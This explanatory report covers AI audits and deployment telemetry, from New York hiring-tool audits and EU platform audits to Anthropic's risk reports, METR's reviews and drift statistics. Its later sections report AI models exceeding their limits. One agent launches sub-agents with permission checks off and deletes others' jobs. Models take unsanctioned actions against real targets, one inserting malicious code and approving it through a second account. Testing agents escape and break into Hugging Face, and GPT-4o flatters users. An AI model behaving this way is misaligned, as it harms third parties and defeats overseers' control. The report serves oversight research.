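Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a large employer has 900 male and 900 female applicants, and the tool advances half of each group. A small employer has 100 of each, and the tool advances 50 men but only 20 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.40. In the pooled data, the tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, so the ratio is 0.94, and both employers could publish that figure.

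Auditors also have a good deal of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor may even exclude data from certain periods if the audit report discloses this. In the benefits example, an audit that excluded the months after March would have missed the fault.

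People in the auditing business have noticed these limits too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate the audits, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* they describe the problems they met with the required metrics, the reliability of the data and the groups covered. Gerchick et al. (2025), who collected 44 published reports covering 116 bias audits, note that some auditors who have carried out these audits say the audits are not holistic evaluations of hiring tools.

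### Why few bad results appear in public

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the Cornell project collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, according to *Null Compliance*. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

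The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 each. A tool falls short if just one of its ratios is low, and the nine low ratios could in principle come from nine different reports. Still, the auditors' accounts of unpublished reports are a strong reason to doubt that the published ones are typical.

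An employer with a bad audit result has good reasons not to publish it. The fine for not complying is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city counts one violation a day. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. The employer can also conclude that its tool doesn't meet the law's definition, perhaps after giving the score slightly less weight in its decisions. It then has no duty to publish anything, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that conclusion.

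Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of them find a low ratio. If 30 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only three of the 50 with bad results do, the public sees 33 reports, of which 9 per cent show a low ratio, compared with 50 per cent of all the audits. Even if every published report is accurate, together they would greatly understate how common low ratios are.

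The researchers found one possible example. Before their study began, an employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

A more favourable explanation is that some employers saw a bad audit, fixed or dropped the tool, and published only the later result. The law would then have worked as its sponsors intended. Researchers can't tell this apart from concealment using the published ratios, which would look the same in both cases. They would need the unpublished audits and hiring data from before and after each one.

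### Audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to a proper test because two assessors can examine the same duty. The Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks from recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. Every year an independent auditor gives an opinion on their compliance, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The European Commission can also investigate and fine the same companies.

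The Commission can draw on evidence beyond a platform's own documents. In July 2025 it reached the preliminary view that the marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. Temu's assessment relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. A mystery shopping exercise by the Commission indicated that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe or otherwise non-compliant goods, such as baby toys and small electronics.

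In February 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view about TikTok, saying it had not adequately assessed how its recommender system and features such as infinite scroll could harm users. In the Commission's view, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok has that information in its own telemetry, so this was a failure to use existing data.

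Neither finding proves that an auditor missed something. An audit opinion can be compared with a Commission finding only if both apply the same standard to the same duty and period. The first audits came out in November 2024 and did not include Temu, which had only just come under these rules. An auditor may also approve how a platform explains its recommender system in its terms of service, which is a separate duty from assessing the harm the system does. Even on risk assessment, a positive opinion could mean either that the platform carried out the required assessment or that the assessment was right.

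### Anthropic's risk reports

Developers of the most capable AI models face a harder task because they have to assess catastrophes that have never happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes one section to misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It then argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage in many of the remaining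 cases. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and to Anthropic's alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

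This changes what the rating means, though not the rating itself. If the risk is low because safeguards work, a somewhat more capable model with the same safeguards may also be safe, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, each new model weakens the case that the risk is low. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would see several layers of protection, while the reviewers thought one of them provided most of the protection.

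Jurkovic and colleagues also had the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they had no access beyond the internal report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

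### What closer access added

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received internal materials and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed staff. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has since fixed some of them. A reviewer could hardly have found these vulnerabilities from documents alone.

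Careful reading of the evidence can also reveal errors. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. This argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and also criticised the sample size, the survey's wording and the coarse answer options.

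A small survey is weak evidence even if everyone answers. If 15 randomly chosen people all say no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

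In November 2026, METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data to assess that section of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

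Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

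| METR's review | Subject | Evidence | Rating accepted | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Report, other non-public material and METR's own tests | Very low | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report | Low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
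| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Internal version and extensive company data | Low | Models may have crossed the early warning threshold |

METR accepted Anthropic's rating all three times, so a reader would learn little from the verdicts alone. METR's reservations are more useful, much as the detailed findings on the Office of Personnel Management were more useful than the agency's overall score.

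### Failures that came to light elsewhere

When Anthropic published its February 2026 report, one of its main safeguards had been off for months on part of its traffic. The company uses automated filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters.

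The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, as ai.rud.is explains. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. But while the filters were off, a count of flags would have shown zero, which could look like good behaviour. An auditor with a contractor's login could have exposed the gap by sending a request that the filters were supposed to block. The METR reviews in the table dealt with other risks, so they are not evidence that METR overlooked this gap.

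Another failure occurred in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to somebody else's real computer system during a test of its hacking ability. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic didn't identify the incident until August, so neither its February reports on the model nor METR's outside reviews that spring could take it into account. In one of those reviews, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment was sensitive enough.

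Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed this one too. By 30 July the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the fourth in an overlooked set of transcripts while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

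METR deserves some indirect credit for the fourth discovery, since Anthropic found the transcripts only because it had to collect evidence for an outsider. So an outside review can expose a failure before the reviewer has read anything. The discovery also depended on Anthropic having kept the transcripts.

Anthropic neither logged one of its employees' use of AI nor covered it with automated monitoring. The employee gave an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, an open-ended job on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. People found out because of the deletion, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

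The UK's AI Security Institute found another problem in late July 2026, when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access but not their normal safeguards. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took two. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

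According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" mainly because of this test, even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was prudent, but Anthropic did so in response to a failure that others had found. Its own method of assessing risk would not have led to the change.

These cases come largely from a company that discloses a lot, so they don't show that Anthropic has more failures than its competitors.

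### AI in government agencies

US federal agencies produce many records about their AI, but outside reviewers have mostly checked whether those records are complete. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 lists, but it did not test whether the listed systems gave wrong answers.

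Under the current rules for high-impact AI, each agency decides whether its own systems qualify, a weakness the rules share with Local Law 144. An outsider can't tell whether a system missing from an agency's high-impact list is harmless or misclassified. Waivers are somewhat easier to check because they are in writing. An inspector general could later check whether systems with waivers failed more often than those without, though the record since the April 2026 deadline is still short.

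Written plans may also assume staff that an agency no longer has. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a person involved in AI tasks was "untenable" after staffing and contract cuts. He wanted to give AI agents minimal privileges and continuously monitor the networks and tools instead (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was one official speaking in general terms, and another at the same event favoured human involvement. A compliance plan that promises human review would look the same whether or not anyone had time to do it, so an auditor would need to see how many outputs people reviewed, how long the reviews took and how often they changed the result.

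The New York State Comptroller found that none of the state agencies in one audit regularly checked its AI for accuracy, bias or reliability, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition system from its own AI review, although such systems clearly counted as AI under the state's guidelines. The office for the ageing was unsure whether the state's AI policy covered a companion device it provided to older people. BABL AI has an interest in such findings because it sells audits, but the Comptroller, who made them, has no such interest.

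New York City has been slow to act on similar findings. A follow-up audit in 2026 found that the city still relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools and had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest yearly report listed a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting or an increase in the number of tools agencies use.

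### Audits of risks that have not yet caused harm

The New York findings are a good argument for audits. Monitoring performance data would not have revealed that the office for the ageing didn't know which policy applied to its device. An office that is unsure about this may not collect performance data at all, or may have nobody responsible for reading them. An auditor can find the gap by asking who would act if the device gave dangerous advice, which takes little effort and works even before the first complaint.

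The argument is stronger for rare and severe risks, because the data would come only after a disaster. It also applies to models that no customer has used yet. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a developer's internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions, since a model can do harm without being released. The agent that deleted other jobs on Anthropic's cluster, for example, did all its damage inside the company.

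But the absence of disasters says very little about whether an auditor was right to call a risk low. Suppose one auditor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is

0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5 per cent for the first, and 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1 per cent for the second.

If two auditors both think a catastrophe is unlikely, but one estimates the risk at ten times the other's figure, five years without a catastrophe are almost equally likely under either estimate. Those years are therefore only very weak evidence for the lower one. Continuous monitoring for catastrophes would have the same problem, since it too would record nothing.

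Auditors can still check the conditions that a catastrophe would depend on, such as whether a model can evade monitoring or whether a filter is switched on. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for much more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she thinks audits of developers could be valuable but says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She also notes that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

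METR's reviews support her point. METR could show that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer because the answers could be counted, but it had no comparable way to check whether "low" correctly described the risk of a catastrophe.

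## What can telemetry from a deployed AI system show, and what does it miss?

Telemetry can show within hours or days that a deployed AI system's inputs, outputs or use have changed. It is much worse at showing whether the outputs are right, because the correct answers often arrive late or never. In three well-documented failures at AI companies in 2025 and 2026, people saw signs of trouble before the company acted. Better data might have helped in two of them. In the third, the alert was accurate, but staff decided to carry on.

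### From log to repair

A signal must pass through six steps before it leads to a correction. In the benefits example, the software first records each application with the applicant's type of employment, stated income and the model's recommendation. A program then measures the weekly refusal rate among self-employed applicants and compares it with a threshold. If the agency sets the threshold at three standard deviations above normal, 21 refusals out of 40 are enough to trigger an alert, and the new web form produces 32. Someone receives the alert, investigates by reading a few files, and finds that the software treats yearly earnings as monthly. The agency then repairs the software. A conscientious agency also reopens the applications that were wrongly refused.

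The signal can get lost at any of these steps. An agency that logs recommendations but not types of employment can't calculate the rate for the self-employed. An alert may go to the mailbox of someone who left in January. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six work is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53 per cent.

Making the measuring step perfect would raise that only to 59 per cent.

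### NIST's six categories

NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. In the resulting report, NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories. The right-hand column applies these categories to the benefits model.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Refusal rate by type of applicant |
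| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and the quality of what they get | Time caseworkers spend on a recommendation before accepting it |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to alter the model without permission |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Share of refusal letters that give the legally required reasons |
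| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Evictions among refused applicants |

The income error would show up quickly in the first row, while the operational, security and compliance figures could all look normal. The human factors row might show why nobody stopped the error. For example, caseworkers might typically accept a recommendation after eight seconds, which is too little time to check anyone's income.

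The six categories describe what to examine, not how often, and Vadlamani and colleagues also use them as targets for audits. Some workshop participants were unsure how the two practices differ, and one asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The report lists this among its open questions.

Participants described problems at almost every step, from collecting logs to fixing faults. Large systems run on many separate machines, which makes it hard to assemble a complete log. Staff often lack reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and have no agreed thresholds for when a change should trigger a review. One participant said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. Others thought organisations underused the telemetry they already had, particularly for understanding how people use their systems. The report also found no trusted general standard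 for monitoring methods, partly because the right measure depends so much on what the system is used for.

These findings come from discussions and a literature review, so they don't show how common each problem is. But the participants included people who run such systems in government and industry, and they had little reason to exaggerate their difficulties.

### Measuring drift in the inputs

Inputs are the easiest place to look for drift because they are available at once. Engineers divide an input into bins, such as income bands, and compare the current share of cases in each bin with the share in an earlier period. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) calls the population stability index (PSI) the dominant tool in industry. Its formula is

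PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*),

where *e* is a bin's earlier share, *a* is its current share, and the sum covers all the bins. A bin adds nothing if its share stays the same. If the share changes, the bin adds a positive amount, whichever way it moved, because (*a* − *e*) and ln(*a*/*e*) have the same sign.

Suppose half of a model's users were under 40 last year, and 60 per cent are now. The index is

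(0.6 − 0.5) ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the customary rule that a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. A shift of ten percentage points would therefore not raise an alert.

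The customary rule ignores the number of cases. Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out in 2021 how the index behaves when nothing has changed. If the two periods contain *n* and *m* cases, then

PSI × *nm* / (*n* + *m*)

approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. For two bins, chance alone takes this product above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. With 100 users in each period, the shift from 50 to 60 per cent gives a product of about 2, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, it gives about 20, which almost certainly isn't. The index is 0.04 in both cases.

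With more bins, the rule can also raise false alerts. For ten bins and 100 cases in each period, the index averages about 0.18 even if the population has not changed, so a monitor set at 0.1 would raise a false alert about five times in six. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small bin can also dominate the total. If a bin was empty in the earlier period, the index becomes infinite. This would happen at the benefits agency if its new form offered "gig work" as an answer for the first time.

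A proper statistical test accounts for chance, but it doesn't show whether a real shift matters. With ten bins and 10,000 cases in each period, the test would flag an index of 0.0034, a change too small to affect most systems.

The index would have revealed the benefits error if someone had applied it to stated income. Suppose 2 per cent of applicants had a monthly income above $5,000 before the error, and 10 per cent appear to after the software starts misreading the yearly figures. With one bin on each side of $5,000, the index is about 0.14, which is enough for an alert. But under the customary rule, that counts as a "small change", even though the software wrongly refuses 20 people a week because of the error.

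### Drift without failure, and failure without drift

Input drift can be harmless. If a university opens nearby and many more students apply for housing benefit, the index for age will rise sharply, but the model may still handle students well. If it does, an engineer who investigates the rise will spend an afternoon on it and find nothing wrong.

Drift is more dangerous when the correct decisions change but the inputs and outputs do not. Suppose the government raises the income limit in July and nobody updates the model. The same kinds of people apply with the same incomes, and the model refuses as many as before, but some of those refusals are now wrong. This still counts as drift because the relation between the outputs and the correct decisions has changed, but no measure of the inputs or outputs alone could detect it.

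A fault present from the start causes no drift. If the agency had launched the model with the faulty form, the misread incomes would have been part of the baseline and the index would have stayed near zero.

Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, notes that indirect monitoring may miss drift that matters clinically, while direct monitoring of outcomes needs data that hospitals may not have readily available. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) therefore judges a drift monitor partly by whether its alerts coincide with unstable performance. The monitor uses a preset alert threshold and compares 30 days of scans at a time, so just after a change, most of its data still predate it. It missed 27 of 479 periods when the researchers counted from the day the drift began, and none of 449 when they started 30 days later.

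Even when outcomes are available, the choice of measure can hide a failure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed, using data from 2016 and 2017 to build it and records from 2018 to 2023 to test it. The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen admitted patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted, rose slightly from 0.860 to an average of 0.875. But the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

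Both results can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model overstates every patient's chance of admission by five percentage points, it still ranks the patients in the same order, but on a day with 150 patients it predicts 7.5 beds too many. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have thought the model was improving.

### Waiting for the right answers

Calculating a model's accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, which for the benefits model come mainly from appeals. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals, and an appeal takes 12 weeks. The agency would see no reversals until the thirteenth week, after about 240 wrong refusals, and would then see only two a week. Applicants who appeal may also differ from those who don't, so the reversals wouldn't give a reliable error rate.

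Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, prompts a nurse to start antibiotics early, the patient may never become seriously ill. The alert could then appear in the records as a false alarm, although it may have saved the patient's life.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) measured how four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation performed after deployment. The organisation didn't retrain the systems or change their thresholds during the study, so any decline had to come from changes outside the systems. One system's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 and another's from 0.80 to 0.75.

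The first system's calibration deteriorated more. A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread out as widely as the real ones, while a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. This system's slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71. If its average level was otherwise right, then among patients whom the system gave a 2 per cent risk, the true risk would be

logit(*p*) = 0.71 × logit(0.02), so *p* ≈ 6 per cent,

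where logit(*p*) is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A doctor who relied on the number would underestimate the danger to these patients by a factor of three, even though the system still ranked patients almost as well as before.

Across the four systems, calibration often worsened before AUROC visibly fell. Missing inputs and late data gave some early warning without anyone having to wait for outcomes, and they were more strongly linked to the decline than changes in the patients were. This is encouraging for telemetry because a computer can count missing laboratory results every hour. But the study covers only four systems in one organisation. It also looks back at declines that had already happened, and it is harder to tell at the time which of many gaps in the data matters.

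### A thousand false alarms

Drift measures look for changes in large groups of cases. A monitor that looks for rare harmful events, such as requests for help with a weapon, has a different problem. Suppose an AI service handles a million interactions a day and ten of them are harmful. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest. On an average day it raises

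0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms are real, so a reviewer who dismissed all of them unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. At five minutes each, reading them properly takes about 84 hours of work a day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001 per cent, for half of the alarms to be real.

A second check can help. If it keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and removes 99 per cent of the false ones, about nine true alarms and ten false ones remain, few enough for one person to review in a morning. Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts in stages like this. These figures hold only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and two similar AI models may well misread the same conversation in the same way.

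The daily number of alarms is also a poor measure of harm. Chance alone makes the number of false alarms vary by about 32 from day to day. If the number of harmful interactions doubled from ten to 20 a day, the monitor would raise only 9.5 more alarms a day on average. Staff who only counted alarms would need about 100 days of data to be confident of such a small rise, and only if the false-alarm rate stayed constant.

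### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's results on standard tests before launch generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

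Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to rely on its metrics, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

The numbers were especially unreliable for this update because it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and OpenAI also used those ratings to judge the A/B test. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model that has learned to win their approval will probably do well in a test of approval, whether or not it gives good advice. Participants in NIST's workshops raised the general problem that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

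Monitoring after the launch worked much better. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored early usage and other signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day. A yearly audit could not have led to a fix nearly that quickly. Even so, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that lasted a few days could reach many of them.

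OpenAI has added tests for sycophancy and says it will now block a launch because of testers' impressions, even if the metrics are good. That seems sensible, but if testers often raise false alarms, the company will be tempted to overrule them again. The new tests also cover a failure that OpenAI already knows about. The federal sensors that missed the SolarWinds intruders were likewise designed to detect known attacks.

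### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

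Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first bug would also have been hard to detect when it affected few requests. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 800 right. Chance moves the score by about 13 questions from one run to the next. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the bug can spoil only about eight answers, so the result would look like ordinary variation. At 16 per cent it could spoil up to 160, but only if Anthropic ran the test on the affected servers at the right time.

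The bug also affected people more unevenly than the average error rate showed. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. An error rate of 0.8 per cent can mean that everyone occasionally gets a bad answer, or that eight users in 1,000 get almost only bad answers. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during the episode. Like the benefits agency, Anthropic needed to break its figures down by the right category, which here was the type of server.

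Users' complaints were the better signal, but they were hard to interpret. The first complaints looked like the usual mix of opinions. The reports also seemed contradictory because the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with the traffic change made that day.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the faulty answers. Most users would probably want to keep these limits despite that drawback. Anthropic promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, more sensitive evaluations, and continuous quality checks on the systems that serve actual users. Of these, the continuous checks should help most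 with a bug that affects only some servers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the dates in the table come from *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

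| Date, 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff, after an automated alert | Suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its systems |
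| 18–19 July | OpenAI employees | Signs that agents had escaped the limits of the test |

The attack began on 9 July, 12 days after the alert at OpenAI, and ended on 13 July. OpenAI's employees began to see signs of escape five or six days after the attack ended, which was two or three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a valid alert in June, and staff found the cause but decided that the test did not need to stop. The investigation therefore did not lead to a fix, much as at Homeland Security, where staff twice dismissed signs of a real intrusion. The decision may have looked reasonable at the time, since agents can misuse a message board without attacking anyone. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded sooner based on some of the early signals.

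Hugging Face used AI to sort its security telemetry and detected the intruders from a combination of signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach staff within minutes, any day of the week. This suggests that alerts could previously take longer to reach staff, although the company doesn't say how long this one took.

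### Where telemetry does not reach

Privacy limits both what a developer can collect and what its engineers can read. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Rao and colleagues cite Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study patterns in conversations without reading each one, as an example of the trade-off between privacy and detail. Suppose such a tool reports only topics that at least 100 people have discussed. It would show how people use the model for homework, but it would leave out a harmful use that appeared in only ten of a million conversations. Clio also can't determine for certain why somebody made a request, such as whether a question about how a poison works came from a novelist or from someone planning a poisoning.

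Outsiders see even less, and what a company publishes can make its monitoring look better than it is. METR suspected this after reading the internal version of Anthropic's risk report.

Developers often can't see what happens inside their customers' systems. A bank or hospital may use a model under a contract that restricts what the developer can see or share. In that case, the developer learns about a problem only if the customer monitors its own use and reports back. The customer sees the results but usually not the model's inner workings or training data. It may also miss some of the use, because employees sometimes use AI tools through personal accounts, and that activity doesn't appear in the employer's logs.

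Telemetry is even more limited for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer receives none from a copy on somebody else's computer unless that person chooses to send it. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't find out who is still running the old one. The people who run the copies can monitor them, and a hospital that keeps a model on its own computers may know more about its performance than any outside company could.

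Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as a barrier to security monitoring, since a model might behave well when it detects that it is being watched and differently when it doesn't. The model's logs could then be accurate and still mislead readers about what it would do elsewhere.

Some harms never appear in a system's data. The benefits model's log ends with a refusal. If the applicant then falls behind on the rent and loses her home, the evidence is in a landlord's letter or a court file. To see that evidence, the agency would have to link its records with those of the courts, which would raise privacy questions.

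Other harms can't be detected in any single case. Suppose a chatbot raises its users' yearly risk of a serious depressive episode from 1 to 1.1 per cent. Among a million users, that means 11,000 episodes instead of 10,000, but nobody could say which 1,000 people would otherwise have stayed well. Reading every conversation wouldn't identify them, because people also talk to chatbots about depression that began for other reasons. To measure the increase, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot, and the telemetry contains no data on those people.

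## How do audited organisations behave under each kind of check?

In studies of pollution control, US counties had cleaner air on days when they knew monitors would run. In India, auditors hired and paid by the factories they audited often reported illegal emissions as legal. In China, reported pollution jumped when stations began sending readings straight to the central government. But in an Indian trial, sensors that sent factories' emissions data to the regulator did not clearly reduce emissions, perhaps because the regulator could not use the data to punish anyone.

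In pollution control, researchers have randomly assigned factories to different kinds of check, or compared official figures with measurements the polluters couldn't influence. The federal security and AI records contain no comparable experiments. Polluters face much the same choice as an agency or an AI company, since they can fix a problem or merely improve how it looks to the checker.

### Known monitoring days

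The US Clean Air Act limits particle pollution, and the EPA uses a network of monitors to decide which counties comply. Many monitors rely on filters that staff must collect and take to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that such a site costs about $41,000 a year to run every day, compared with $21,000 to run every sixth day. It therefore lets many sites run every sixth day, and it publishes the dates for the whole next year.

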